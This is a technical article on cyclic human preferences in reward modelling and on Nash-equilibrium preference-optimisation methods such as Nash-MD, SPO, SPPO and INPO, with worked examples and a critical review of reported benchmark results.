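The score x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping X and Y only changes its sign. The predicted probabilities of X beating Y and Y beating X therefore add up to 1, and every response ties with itself. Training uses the same loss as Bradley–Terry, with this score in place of the difference in rewards.

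Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every response X has the vector (r(X), 1), so the score is r(X) − r(Y). The model can represent a cycle only if the second coordinate varies too.

The language model needs only K passes for K responses. Comparing all the pairs still takes about K² calculations, but each is only a few multiplications. However, because the model processes each response separately, it can't check a claim in one against another, as a pairwise model can.

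### The ten raters in two dimensions

The score is the logarithm of the odds. For the ten raters, the model therefore has to produce scores of 0.405 for A over B, 0.405 for B over C and 0.847 for C over A. One block with a weight of 1 is enough:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 0.405)
- C = (−1, −0.847)

The formula gives 1 × 0.405 − 0 × 0 = 0.405 for A over B, 0 × (−0.847) − 0.405 × (−1) = 0.405 for B over C, and (−1) × 0 − (−0.847) × 1 = 0.847 for C over A. The logistic function turns these scores into probabilities of 60%, 60% and 70%.

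One block can represent any three responses whose win rates lie strictly between 0 and 1. Their scores form a 3 × 3 table S that is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. The swap leaves the determinant unchanged, but reversing every sign in a 3 × 3 table reverses the sign of its determinant. So det S = −det S, which means that det S = 0 and S has rank at most 2. One block can produce exactly the skew-symmetric tables of rank at most 2. With more responses the rank can be higher, and Zhang and colleagues prove that k blocks are enough for any 2k responses.

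Their implementation is slightly more restrictive, because it scales every vector to length 1 to keep training stable. With one block, the score then depends only on the angle between two vectors, and the largest log-odds in a three-way cycle must be smaller than the sum of the other two. The ten raters' win rates narrowly fail this condition (the largest log-odds is 0.847 and the other two sum to 0.811), so a single block can come very close to those rates but not match them. Two blocks can match them, because part of each vector's length can go in the second block.

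The extra freedom also means that the model infers less about pairs that nobody has compared. If nobody compares A with C, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. In the GPM, we could replace C's second coordinate, −0.847, with any other number without changing the predictions for the other two pairs. The comparisons of A with B and B with C therefore don't determine the prediction for A against C, and the model must rely on what it learned from similar responses to other prompts.

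### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The ten raters' preferences combine a cycle with a weak ranking. Summing each response's log-odds against the others and dividing by the number of responses gives scores of −0.147 for A, 0 for B and 0.147 for C. The differences between these scores are the transitive part of the preferences, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

| | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
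|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | −0.147 | 0.553 |
| B over C | 0.405 | −0.147 | 0.553 |
| C over A | 0.847 | 0.295 | 0.553 |

Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding. The cyclic part is the average of the three log-odds, and on its own it would give each response in the cycle a 63% win rate over the next. The transitive part is an ordinary reward that ranks the responses C, B, A. It is close to the Bradley–Terry fit, which puts C 0.134 above B, but differs because Bradley–Terry matches average win rates and this calculation matches average log-odds.

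The method comes from research on games between AI agents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) applied it to tables of results, where the transitive part is each agent's average performance. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) then proved that the same split exists when the players are points in a continuous space, such as the possible settings of a neural network. *The Network HHD* (2020) shows that the transitive part is also the scalar reward that best fits the original scores. IPO finds the same best fit, using margins instead of log-odds. For the ten raters, it missed each target by 1.33, which was the cyclic part of that target.

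A large cyclic part doesn't imply that majorities cycle. In the earlier example with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95%, the cyclic part is 0.98, much larger than for the ten raters, but the transitive part favours A over C by 1.18, which is larger still. *The Network HHD* explains that whether there is a cycle depends on the relative sizes of the two parts. The transitive part also doesn't always rank the response that beats the others first. In this example it puts B first, even though A beats both B and C.

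The split between transitive and cyclic parts also depends on how we measure preferences and which responses we include. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) allows one player's advantage over another to be either a margin or log-odds. With margins, the transitive part ranks responses by Borda score. If the ten raters saw three copies of C, the transitive part of the log-odds would rank B above C, just as duplicates changed the Bradley–Terry ranking. We therefore can't treat the transitive part as a response's true quality and the cyclic part as a separate matter of taste.

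### Building the split into the model

Huang and colleagues use this decomposition in their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds an ordinary reward to the GPM's score:

s(X ≻ Y) = r(X) − r(Y) + (GPM score of X against Y).

One language model produces both the reward and the vector, so K responses still need only K passes.

HRC adds the reward because it can be hard to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle in the GPM. In one block, a response beats the responses whose vectors lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. The vectors of a cycle's members are spread around the whole circle, so no half-turn contains them all, and no other response can beat every one of them. Two blocks can represent both patterns, with the cycle in one block and the dominant response's advantage in the other. In HRC, a high enough reward can represent that advantage instead.

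Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of blocks, there is some cycle for which the model can't also represent a dominant response, one that beats every response in the cycle. Their proof assumes that every block already represents the same cycle. If the vectors could be set freely, one block could represent that cycle and another could represent the dominant response. The claim is true for some other cycles, where matching the exact log-odds takes every block and each response's log-odds against the others add up to zero. Any additional response's scores against the members of such a cycle must also add up to zero, so it can't beat them all. It is less clear how often this matters for real responses.

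The GPM part of HRC is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero across responses. When Huang and colleagues checked a trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53 out of a maximum of 1. They acknowledge that this part may therefore contain some of the ranking. Training rewards only the accuracy of the total score, so the model can divide the ranking between HRC's two parts, and the size of the "cyclic" part doesn't measure how cyclic the raters' preferences are.

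### Accuracy on constructed cycles

To test whether their model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic data from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt where A was rated higher than B on one criterion, B higher than C on another, and C higher than A on a third (or on the first again). In each pair, they labelled as preferred the response that was rated higher on the criterion used for that pair. The researchers created these cycles, which no rater had expressed, by changing the criterion from pair to pair without telling the model which one applied.

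The GPM predicted 100% of the labels in each of four cyclic datasets made for the paper, which had between 216 and 363 instances each. Bradley–Terry models predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Only the third result fits the paper's abstract, which describes Bradley–Terry as behaving "like a random guess" on such data. Any ranking of three responses matches either one or two of the three labels in a cycle, so no scalar reward can do better than 66.7%, and the other three Bradley–Terry models came close to that limit.

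The result confirms that the GPM can fit cycles, but is weak evidence that the model can predict them for new prompts. The models trained for 50 passes through these small datasets, and the accuracy figures come from different pairs in the same datasets.

Huang and colleagues built a harder version by adding a fourth response that was better than the other three on all the selected criteria. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the fourth response as the best, which gave them the right answer on three of the six pairs while they still guessed on the other three. It then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage sooner than a GPM with two blocks and reached a higher final accuracy. A GPM with one block never learned the cycle, as the argument about half-turns predicts. A scalar reward could have got at most five of the six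 pairs right, or 83%.

Zhang and colleagues also present two sets of UltraFeedback responses as examples of cycles that arise even when the criteria stay the same. But they report no votes, and only suggest why some evaluators might prefer A to B, others B to C and others C to A. The ratings they print are evidence against a cycle. In their example about an arts centre in Mississippi, C is rated higher than B on three of the four criteria, and higher than A on two, with one tie. If each criterion counts as one vote, C beats both of the others, so there is no cycle.

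### Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks

Both groups also trained their models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark where a model must pick the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues added RewardBench 2, where most questions require picking the best of four answers. They used two base models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The table shows average accuracy, with a range where the researchers tried several vector sizes.

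| Benchmark and study | Base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma | 74.9% | 80.3–82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama | 90.6% | 91.4–91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma | 79.8% | 80.8–81.0% | 81.8–82.2% |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.8–92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% | 57.1–57.6% |
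| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% | 70.7–71.0% |

Zhang and colleagues reported the largest gain, with the best GPM beating Bradley–Terry by 7.4 percentage points with Gemma. When Huang and colleagues retrained both models on a version of the same data, the gap shrank to 1.2 points, mainly because their Bradley–Terry model scored much higher than Zhang and colleagues' had. On RewardBench 2, the GPM had no consistent advantage. HRC scored highest in every comparison, beating Bradley–Terry by 0.9 to 2.4 points, but the tables give single scores without error bars.

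Even if these gains are real, they are unlikely to come from representing cycles. Every question on these benchmarks has answers labeled better and worse, so the labels contain no cycles and a scalar reward could score 100%. The training data probably contain few cycles as well, since a typical dataset has only one pair per prompt. If raters judged different pairs by different criteria, a model with several coordinates might still make fewer mistakes on new answers by learning the criteria separately, but neither study tests this.

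Extra capacity and details of training are simpler explanations. The GPM and HRC have more outputs than the Bradley–Terry model, and they use weights that change with the prompt. When Huang and colleagues replaced these weights with a fixed one, the best Gemma result on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.6% to 56.5%, about level with the best GPM. For Llama with the larger vectors, the same change raised accuracy from 70.7% to 71.0%, and removing the restriction on vector length raised it to 71.3%, the highest Llama score in the paper. Zhang and colleagues' results vary in a similar way, with some versions of their Llama model without the length restriction scoring between 90.2% and 90.4%, slightly below Bradley–Terry.

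HRC's advantage over the GPM can't come from representing more kinds of preference either. Apart from differences in scaling, an HRC model with one cyclic block is a two-block GPM with one block restricted to an ordinary reward. Yet with the two base models, it scored 1.2 and 1.3 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the unrestricted two-block GPM. If the difference isn't due to chance, HRC benefits from being biased towards a ranking.

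Huang and colleagues take their results on the Ties part of RewardBench 2, where several answers are equally correct, as evidence that HRC handles complex preferences well. With Llama, HRC scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry 73.53%. All scores on this part are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that it has 102 questions and that HRC got one more right than Bradley–Terry.

To separate the effect of representing cycles from the effect of added capacity, researchers could give a Bradley–Terry model the same extra layers and prompt-dependent weights but combine its outputs into a single reward. They would also need test data with enough labels per pair to show whether people's preferences contain the cycles a model predicts.

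## Algorithms that search for the equilibrium

The ten raters' equilibrium takes only four lines of algebra because there are only three answers. A language model can give far too many responses for anyone to write out a table of win rates and solve it, so developers have to sample a few responses at a time, compare them, and adjust the policy in small steps. But the opponent changes along with the policy, and with the most obvious training method the policy never converges.

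### Why self-play goes in circles

Always switching to the best reply takes the ten raters' policy from A to C to B and back to A. Smaller steps look like a natural remedy. In self-play, the policy competes with its own current version and shifts probability towards the responses that win:

new probability of y ∝ current probability of y × exp(η · win rate of y against the current policy).

Here η is the step size, and ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights, or Hedge.

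Small steps turn the jumps into a smooth loop. If the policy starts with equal probabilities and takes very small steps, it passes through these points and then returns to the start:

| Point on the loop | A | B | C | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | C, which wins 53% |
| C at its highest | 20% | 39% | 41% | B, which wins 52% |
| B at its highest | 17% | 67% | 17% | A, which wins 53% |
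| A at its highest | 41% | 39% | 20% | C, which wins 54% |

The equilibrium (25% A, 50% B, 25% C) lies inside the loop, and the policy never gets closer to it. We can prove this by tracking the KL divergence of the policy from the equilibrium:

1. Using margins in the formula instead of win rates changes nothing after rescaling. Let Z be the number we divide by when we rescale, which is the average of exp(η · margin) over the current policy's responses.
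2. The equilibrium ties with every answer, so its average margin against the current policy is zero. Each step therefore changes the KL divergence by exactly log Z.
3. The current policy's average margin against itself is also zero. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least 1 and log Z is at least 0.

The policy therefore moves farther from the equilibrium at every step, unless it is already there. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

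With small steps, the average of the policies over a full lap is the equilibrium. Each response's probability ends the lap where it began, so its gains and losses cancel out, and its average margin against the policies on that lap must be zero. This average margin equals the response's margin against the average policy. Every response therefore ties with the average policy, and none beats it.

Munos and colleagues explain that the same is true of many standard methods for games of this kind, where the average policy converges but the individual policies may oscillate. Fictitious play, one of the oldest of these methods, also uses the average during training, because each new policy is the best reply to the average of all the earlier ones.

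The average is awkward to use with a large model because every past version has to be available. To draw a response from the average, a developer picks a past version at random and generates the response with it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, and a hundred past versions take up 1.4 terabytes. Averaging the versions' parameters would produce a single model, but its probabilities generally wouldn't equal the average of the versions' probabilities. Munos and colleagues tried this as an approximation, called Nash-EMA, and acknowledge that it has no guarantee. Keeping only the last version takes less storage, but that version could be anywhere on the loop when training stops.

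### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the last policy converges. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the update above. Nash-MD makes one change to the game and one to the opponent.

The modified game has the KL penalty described earlier, with its weight now written τ instead of β and the reference policy written μ. It has exactly one equilibrium, for a reason that fits in a few lines. In any equilibrium π, the probability of each response is proportional to μ(y) · exp(w(y)/τ), where w(y) is its win rate against π. Suppose that π and π′ are both equilibria:

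1. Take the logarithm of each formula and subtract. For every response, log π(y) − log π′(y) equals the difference between its two win rates divided by τ, plus a constant.
2. Multiply both sides by π(y) − π′(y) and add up over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π).
3. The right side becomes [P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ π′) − P(π′ ≻ π) + P(π′ ≻ π′)]/τ. This is (½ − 1 + ½)/τ, or zero.
4. Neither KL divergence can be negative, so both are zero and the two policies are the same.

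The second change is that the policy doesn't compete with its current version. Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

mixture(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

A geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities. With equal weights, a response with a probability of 40% under one policy and 10% under the other gets √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20% before rescaling. The update then starts from the mixture and favours the responses that beat it:

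new π(y) ∝ mixture(y) · exp(η · win rate of y against the mixture).

Each step thus pulls the policy partway back to the reference policy before moving it towards the winners. Developers need to store only two models, the current one and the reference.

### The first steps for the ten raters

Suppose the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, training starts from that policy, and the step size is 1. The first mixture is uniform for any τ. Against this mixture, A wins 46.7% of the time, B 50% and C 53.3%. The update multiplies their probabilities, each one third, by exp(0.467) = 1.595, exp(0.5) = 1.649 and exp(0.533) = 1.705 respectively. After rescaling, the policy gives A with probability 0.322, B with 0.333 and C with 0.345.

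The policy moves towards C first, although the equilibrium without a penalty gives B most often. Against a uniform opponent, a response's win rate depends only on its total wins, so the first step favours C, the response with the highest Borda score, as a reward model would. Once C becomes more common, B gains because it beats C. The table continues the calculation with τ = 0.1 and the same step size.

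| Steps taken | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 32.2% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 25.8% | 35.1% | 39.1% |
| 20 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| 30 | 23.3% | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| Limit with step size 1 | 23.5% | 38.7% | 37.8% |
| Equilibrium with τ = 0.1 | 23.9% | 38.9% | 37.2% |

The limit differs slightly from the equilibrium because the opponent is the mixture rather than the policy itself. The difference disappears if the step size shrinks during training, since the mixture then approaches the current policy.

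The penalty also determines which answer the regularised equilibrium favours. It gives C most often if τ is above about 0.12, and B most often if τ is below that. A developer who uses a strong penalty could therefore solve the game exactly and still get a policy that favours the same answer as a scalar reward.

### What the theorem guarantees

Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(equilibrium ‖ new policy) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(equilibrium ‖ old policy) + 2η².

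Mixing in the reference policy provides the factor 1 − ητ. Moving towards the winners adds at most 2η², because the equilibrium policy never loses to the mixture in the regularised game. If η stayed constant, the second term would eventually stop further progress. They therefore use the step size 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, which starts at 1/τ and shrinks, and obtain after T steps

KL(equilibrium ‖ policy) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

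The bound applies to the last policy and doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, which matters for language models. But it is often far larger than the actual divergence. For the ten raters with τ = 0.1, the policy reaches 22% A, 37% B and 41% C after four steps with the theorem's step sizes. Its KL divergence from the equilibrium is then about 0.004, while the bound is 160.

The bound also guarantees little for training runs of realistic length. In their experiments with a language model, Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, which gives a bound of 12.5. With a divergence that large, a typical response from the equilibrium policy could be hundreds of thousands of times less likely under the trained policy. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 1.25 million steps.

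The penalty alone may be enough to stop the circling. Munos and colleagues describe a related method, MTPO, that keeps the penalty but uses the current policy as the opponent. Its last policy also converges, but the guaranteed speed depends on the probability of the rarest response the reference policy can give, which is tiny for long texts. The mixture's main theoretical advantage is therefore that its guarantee doesn't get worse when some responses are very rare.

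### From the theorem to a language model

The version that Munos and colleagues trained differs from the one in the theorem. For each prompt, the current policy generates a response y and the opponent generates a response y′. A preference model compares them, and training changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ log[π(y)/μ(y)].

The policy takes one small step in this direction before its opponent changes, while the theorem assumes that it finds the best update against each opponent. The reference policy's share of the mixture is also a separate, fixed setting. When this share is 0, the method is self-play, and when it is 1, the method trains the policy to beat the reference policy, as IPO does when the reference policy is its fixed opponent.

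Computing the exact mixture would require rescaling over all possible texts, so Munos and colleagues make a further approximation when sampling and mix the two models' predictions one token at a time. The result can differ from the exact mixture. Suppose that both models begin with "yes" or "no" equally often and agree completely on what follows "yes". After "no", one model continues with "but" 90% of the time and "because" 10%, and the other does the reverse. An exact mixture with equal weights gives "yes" 62.5% of the time, because a geometric mixture gives less weight to texts on which the models disagree, while the token-by-token version gives "yes" 50% of the time. The researchers leave the analysis of this difference for future work, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the method they ran.

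### One player and a queue of trajectories

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann et al., 2024) introduces a simpler form of self-play for control tasks, where each response is a trajectory. Programs that solve such games often train two players against each other, which takes twice the memory and tends to be unstable. The paper proves that one player is enough, because two players that start with the same policy and follow the same rule face the same problem and make the same update, so they remain identical at every later step.

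Their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), works as follows:

1. The policy produces a new trajectory.
2. A judge compares it with each trajectory in a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones.
3. The new trajectory's reward is its average result in these comparisons. The method divides this reward equally among the trajectory's time steps, which doesn't change which policy is best.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
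5. The new trajectory joins the queue and the oldest one leaves.

SPO gets its reward from the comparisons, so developers can use existing reinforcement learning software without training a separate reward model. The same trajectory can earn a different reward later, when the queue contains stronger opponents.

The method needs a judge that can make a very large number of comparisons. The 900 human comparisons used to train the simulated robot to do backflips would be enough for only 9 to 90 trajectories here. Swamy and colleagues used programmed preferences, which take almost no effort to query. For cases where comparisons are scarce, they suggest training a pairwise preference model on a fixed dataset and using it as the judge, but they didn't test this.

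The queue also has to change for language models, because comparing answers to different prompts makes no sense. The policy must generate several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares those with each other.

The theorem for SPO covers the average of all the policies. With many standard algorithms, the best rival's advantage over this average after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. The advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/T if one response is clearly best, which in the simplest version of the result means that it beats each rival by a larger margin than any rival beats another. The earlier example with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95% has a Condorcet winner but doesn't meet this condition.

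In practice, SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover this choice. When preferences cycle, the meaning of "best" is also unclear, because the ranking of the saved policies depends on which opponent each one faces in validation.

Swamy and colleagues point out that standard preference training may also approach the equilibrium on average if developers update the reward model often enough with fresh comparisons. The fitted rewards rank responses by their win rate against the policy that generated the pairs, so a small policy step towards higher reward is close to a step of self-play. Much of the difference between standard training and self-play comes from how far the policy moves before developers update its rewards.

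### Self-play for language models

The similarly named SPPO adapts self-play to language models. It comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. For each prompt, the current policy π_t generates K responses, and a preference model compares all of them with each other. Let ŵ(y) be the average win rate of response y in these comparisons. The next policy π minimises the average of

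(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η(ŵ(y) − ½))².

Training raises the log-probability of a response that wins more than half the time, in proportion to its margin, and lowers it for one that wins less than half the time. For the ten raters, with a uniform start and η = 1, the target changes are −0.033 for A, 0 for B and 0.033 for C, which give almost the same policy as the first step of Nash-MD.

The ½ in the loss replaces the logarithm of the number that rescales the probabilities, which takes a lot of computation to estimate. The replacement is accurate when steps are small or win rates are close to one half. But suppose half of the policy's responses win 80% of the time, the other half win 20%, and η is 10. Bringing the loss to zero would require making the first half 20 times as likely, which is impossible because their total probability is already 50%. Training therefore reaches a compromise.

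Wu and colleagues chose a loss for single responses because pairwise losses such as DPO and IPO depend only on the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. If both responses start at a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%, the gap grows even though the chosen response has become less likely. SPPO gives each response its own target, which discourages this outcome.

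Getting the extra information requires more comparisons, but Wu and colleagues limited the computation by using a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. They prove that the average policy converges at a rate of 1/√T if each step minimises the exact loss. As with the simple self-play loop, this doesn't guarantee that the last policy converges.

Two other methods train on pairs of responses. According to Wu and colleagues, *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to predict differences in win rate, but its practical version uses the DPO loss on pairs chosen by GPT-4's scores. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO, 2024) uses a squared loss similar to IPO's, so the only feedback it needs is which response won. INPO has to draw new pairs from the current policy each round, because the loss matches the intended self-play step only if both responses come from that policy.

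### Methods in which the last policy converges

Cai and colleagues divide recent methods by whether the average policy or the last one converges. They say the average converges in SPO, SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization, while the last policy converges in INPO and several newer methods. They consider last-policy convergence more desirable because developers can use the final model directly.

One way to get there without a penalty is to anticipate the opponent's next move. The extragradient method does this in two stages:

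1. Take a trial step, as in ordinary self-play.
2. Measure each response's win rate against the trial policy. Go back to the original policy and use these win rates for the real step.

When both stages multiply probabilities by exponentials, as self-play does, the method is a form of mirror prox. For the ten raters, a trial step from the uniform policy makes C slightly more probable. B wins 50.2% of the time against the resulting trial policy, compared with 50% against the uniform policy, so the real step begins to favour B earlier than self-play would.

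Near the ten raters' equilibrium, with a step size of 1, ordinary self-play increases the KL divergence by about 0.5% per step, while the extragradient method, with its small correction, reduces it by about 0.5%. With a step size of 10, self-play increases the divergence by 50% per step and the extragradient method reduces it by 25%.

However, each step needs two rounds of sampling and comparison. Optimistic mirror descent avoids the second round by using the change in win rates since the previous step to predict the next change, and Swamy and colleagues note that it could be used inside SPO. Munos and colleagues cite proofs that the last policy converges for both approaches, but these proofs generally assume exact win rates. If a developer estimates win rates from a few responses, the error can easily be larger than a correction of 0.2 percentage points.

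A developer can also keep the KL penalty but change the reference policy. The developer solves the regularised game, makes its solution the new reference policy, and solves the game again. For the ten raters with τ = 0.1, the first solution is 24% A, 39% B and 37% C, and the second is 19% A, 46% B and 35% C. Each round reduces the KL divergence from the 25–50–25 equilibrium by exactly the divergence between the new solution and the old one, so the policy never moves away from the equilibrium. But the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the original model, where the preference model is most reliable.

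### Responses that the policy rarely tries

Most convergence theorems assume that the win rates are known. In practice, training only provides information about the responses the policy generates, and it may never generate a very good one. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be when the penalty is weak.

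Suppose that one response always beats every other response, but the reference policy gives it only once in a billion samples. With a penalty of weight τ, the response's odds in equilibrium are exp(1/(2τ)) times its odds under the reference policy. For τ = 0.02 this factor is about 72 billion, so the equilibrium policy gives the response almost 99% of the time. A policy that starts from the reference policy and learns only from its own samples is unlikely to find it.

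Nan and colleagues construct a case in which INPO fails for this reason. They prove that it has at least a 1 − δ chance of staying a fixed distance from equilibrium throughout training if the number of sampled pairs is below roughly

(δ/4) · exp(1/(4τ)).

For τ = 0.02 and δ = ½, that is about 33,500 pairs. For τ = 0.008, the weight that Munos and colleagues used, it is nearly 5 trillion. For τ = 0.1, it is less than two, so the result matters only when the penalty is weak. The result also describes a worst case, and a reference policy that already gives good responses fairly often would avoid the problem.

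Their solution, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy, the explorer, which looks for opponents about which the data contain little information. Training compares the explorer's responses with responses from earlier versions of the main policy. Another term in the loss stabilises training by keeping the main policy from moving too far from its own recent responses. The researchers prove that the number of samples ENPO needs no longer grows exponentially as τ shrinks. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate policies. The search for the explorer requires too much computation for a language model, so they trained a version that approximates this search.

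### Comparing the methods

The rates in the table are for different quantities. Nash-MD's rate is for the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium. The rates for SPO and SPPO are for the gap between the best rival's win rate against the policy and the policy's own lowest win rate. This gap is 20 percentage points for a policy that always gives C.

| Method | Opponent | What converges | Guarantee | Samples per step |
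|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | current policy; in practice, a queue of recent trajectories | average policy | 1/√T, or 1/T with a clearly best response | one trajectory, 10–100 comparisons |
| Nash-MD | mixture of current and reference policies | last policy | 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | two responses and one comparison per prompt |
| SPPO | current policy | average policy | 1/√T | K responses and about K²/2 comparisons per prompt |
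| INPO | current policy | last policy | can need exponentially many samples as τ shrinks | two responses and one comparison per pair |
| Extragradient | trial version of the next policy | last policy | exponentially fast in some settings | two rounds of sampling |
| ENPO | current policy, with an explorer to find new comparisons | performance averaged over training | no exponential dependence on 1/τ | pairs from an earlier policy and the explorer, plus fresh responses |

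Nash-MD has the most useful guarantee for a developer who can keep only one trained model, but it converges to the regularised equilibrium. Weakening the regularisation penalty brings that equilibrium closer to the policy that no rival beats. It also loosens the convergence bound and makes good but rare responses harder to find.

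## Whether training for the equilibrium gives better models

Convergence theorems describe how close a policy gets to the equilibrium, but not whether people prefer the resulting model. In several reported experiments, policies trained with equilibrium methods outscored policies trained with more conventional methods. Even if these gains are real, they may not come from handling cyclic preferences. Equilibrium methods also collect fresh responses in each round, and often use a different preference model, a different loss or more tuning. Any of these could improve a model even if preferences were transitive.

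### Early results

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the summaries. The best Nash-MD policy beat a policy trained with a reward model in 59.8% of comparisons, while the plain self-play policy beat it in only 48.9%. The researchers don't claim that this settles whether training for the equilibrium is generally better than training with a reward model.

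Self-play and Nash-MD both learned from a pairwise preference model, which can represent cycles, so being able to represent cycles wasn't enough on its own to beat the baseline. The 59.8% is also the best result among several variants, and choosing the best afterwards makes a method look better than it is. The baseline's feedback came from a reward model instead of a pairwise preference model, which could account for some of the difference.

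Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks with programmed preferences, some of them intransitive. They report that SPO learned more efficiently than methods with a reward model and handled the intransitive preferences. This is good evidence that SPO can handle cycles, but the researchers built the cycles in, so we can't tell how much this ability would help with human raters.

Wu and colleagues report that SPPO brought Mistral 7B to a win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, and Llama 3 8B to 38.8%. These length-controlled figures estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long, because AI judges tend to favour longer ones. SPPO also did better than iterative versions of DPO and IPO on other benchmarks. But it uses a different kind of loss from DPO and IPO, which could improve results even if preferences had no cycles.

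### Three preference models with the same optimiser

In the most direct test, Huang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on feedback from Bradley–Terry, GPM and their own HRC preference models. They built each preference model twice, once from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and once from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Training lasted three rounds, with five new responses to each prompt per round.

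All three comparisons used SPPO. A fourth policy combined HRC with a modified optimiser, dynamic self-play preference optimization (DSPPO), which changes the weights of HRC's two parts from round to round. The table shows the results after the third round. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4o mini. In Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer to a difficult prompt with one from an early version of GPT-4. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations on a scale from 1 to 10.

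| Preference model and optimiser | Built from | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 33.13% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | Gemma | 40.08% | 40.9% | 8.08 |
| GPM, SPPO | Gemma | 40.25% | 42.1% | 7.70 |
| HRC, SPPO | Gemma | 43.00% | 43.6% | 8.11 |
| HRC, DSPPO | Gemma | 44.75% | 46.8% | 8.24 |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | Llama | 40.56% | 43.7% | 7.99 |
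| GPM, SPPO | Llama | 41.14% | 41.2% | 7.55 |
| HRC, SPPO | Llama | 40.62% | 44.6% | 8.21 |
| HRC, DSPPO | Llama | 41.90% | 44.7% | 7.86 |

The 44.75% and 46.8% highlighted in the abstract come from changing both the preference model and the optimiser, but most of the improvement needed neither change. With the Gemma preference models, SPPO on Bradley–Terry feedback already produced 60% of the total gain on AlpacaEval and 65% on Arena-Hard. With the Llama preference models, it produced 85% and 93% respectively.

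The experiment can't show whether searching for the equilibrium works better, because none of the policies came from ordinary reward maximisation. It does give evidence on whether representing cycles helps. If representing them helps, the GPM should beat Bradley–Terry, but it scored higher in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. HRC scored higher than Bradley–Terry in all six, but by margins that varied from 0.06 to 2.92 percentage points on AlpacaEval.

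Differences of this size could be due to chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, although comparing two models on the same prompts reduces the error in their difference. Results also vary between training runs of the same model. Nan and colleagues repeated each training run three times in a similar experiment and found standard deviations between 0.4 and 3.1 points on this benchmark. Huang and colleagues report only one score for each method.

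A more accurate preference model doesn't explain the results well either. The Llama-based HRC model was far more accurate on RewardBench 2 than the Gemma-based one, yet policies trained with the Gemma-based model did better on AlpacaEval, regardless of the optimiser. Small differences in accuracy between preference models are therefore weak evidence of which one will train the better policy.

### How much weight the cycles had

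Write s_T for the reward difference in HRC's score and s_C for the supposedly cyclic part. In round t, DSPPO uses

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) s_T + (1 − λ/√t) s_C.

With λ = 1, the setting behind the highlighted results, the weights are:

| Round | Weight of the reward difference | Weight of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

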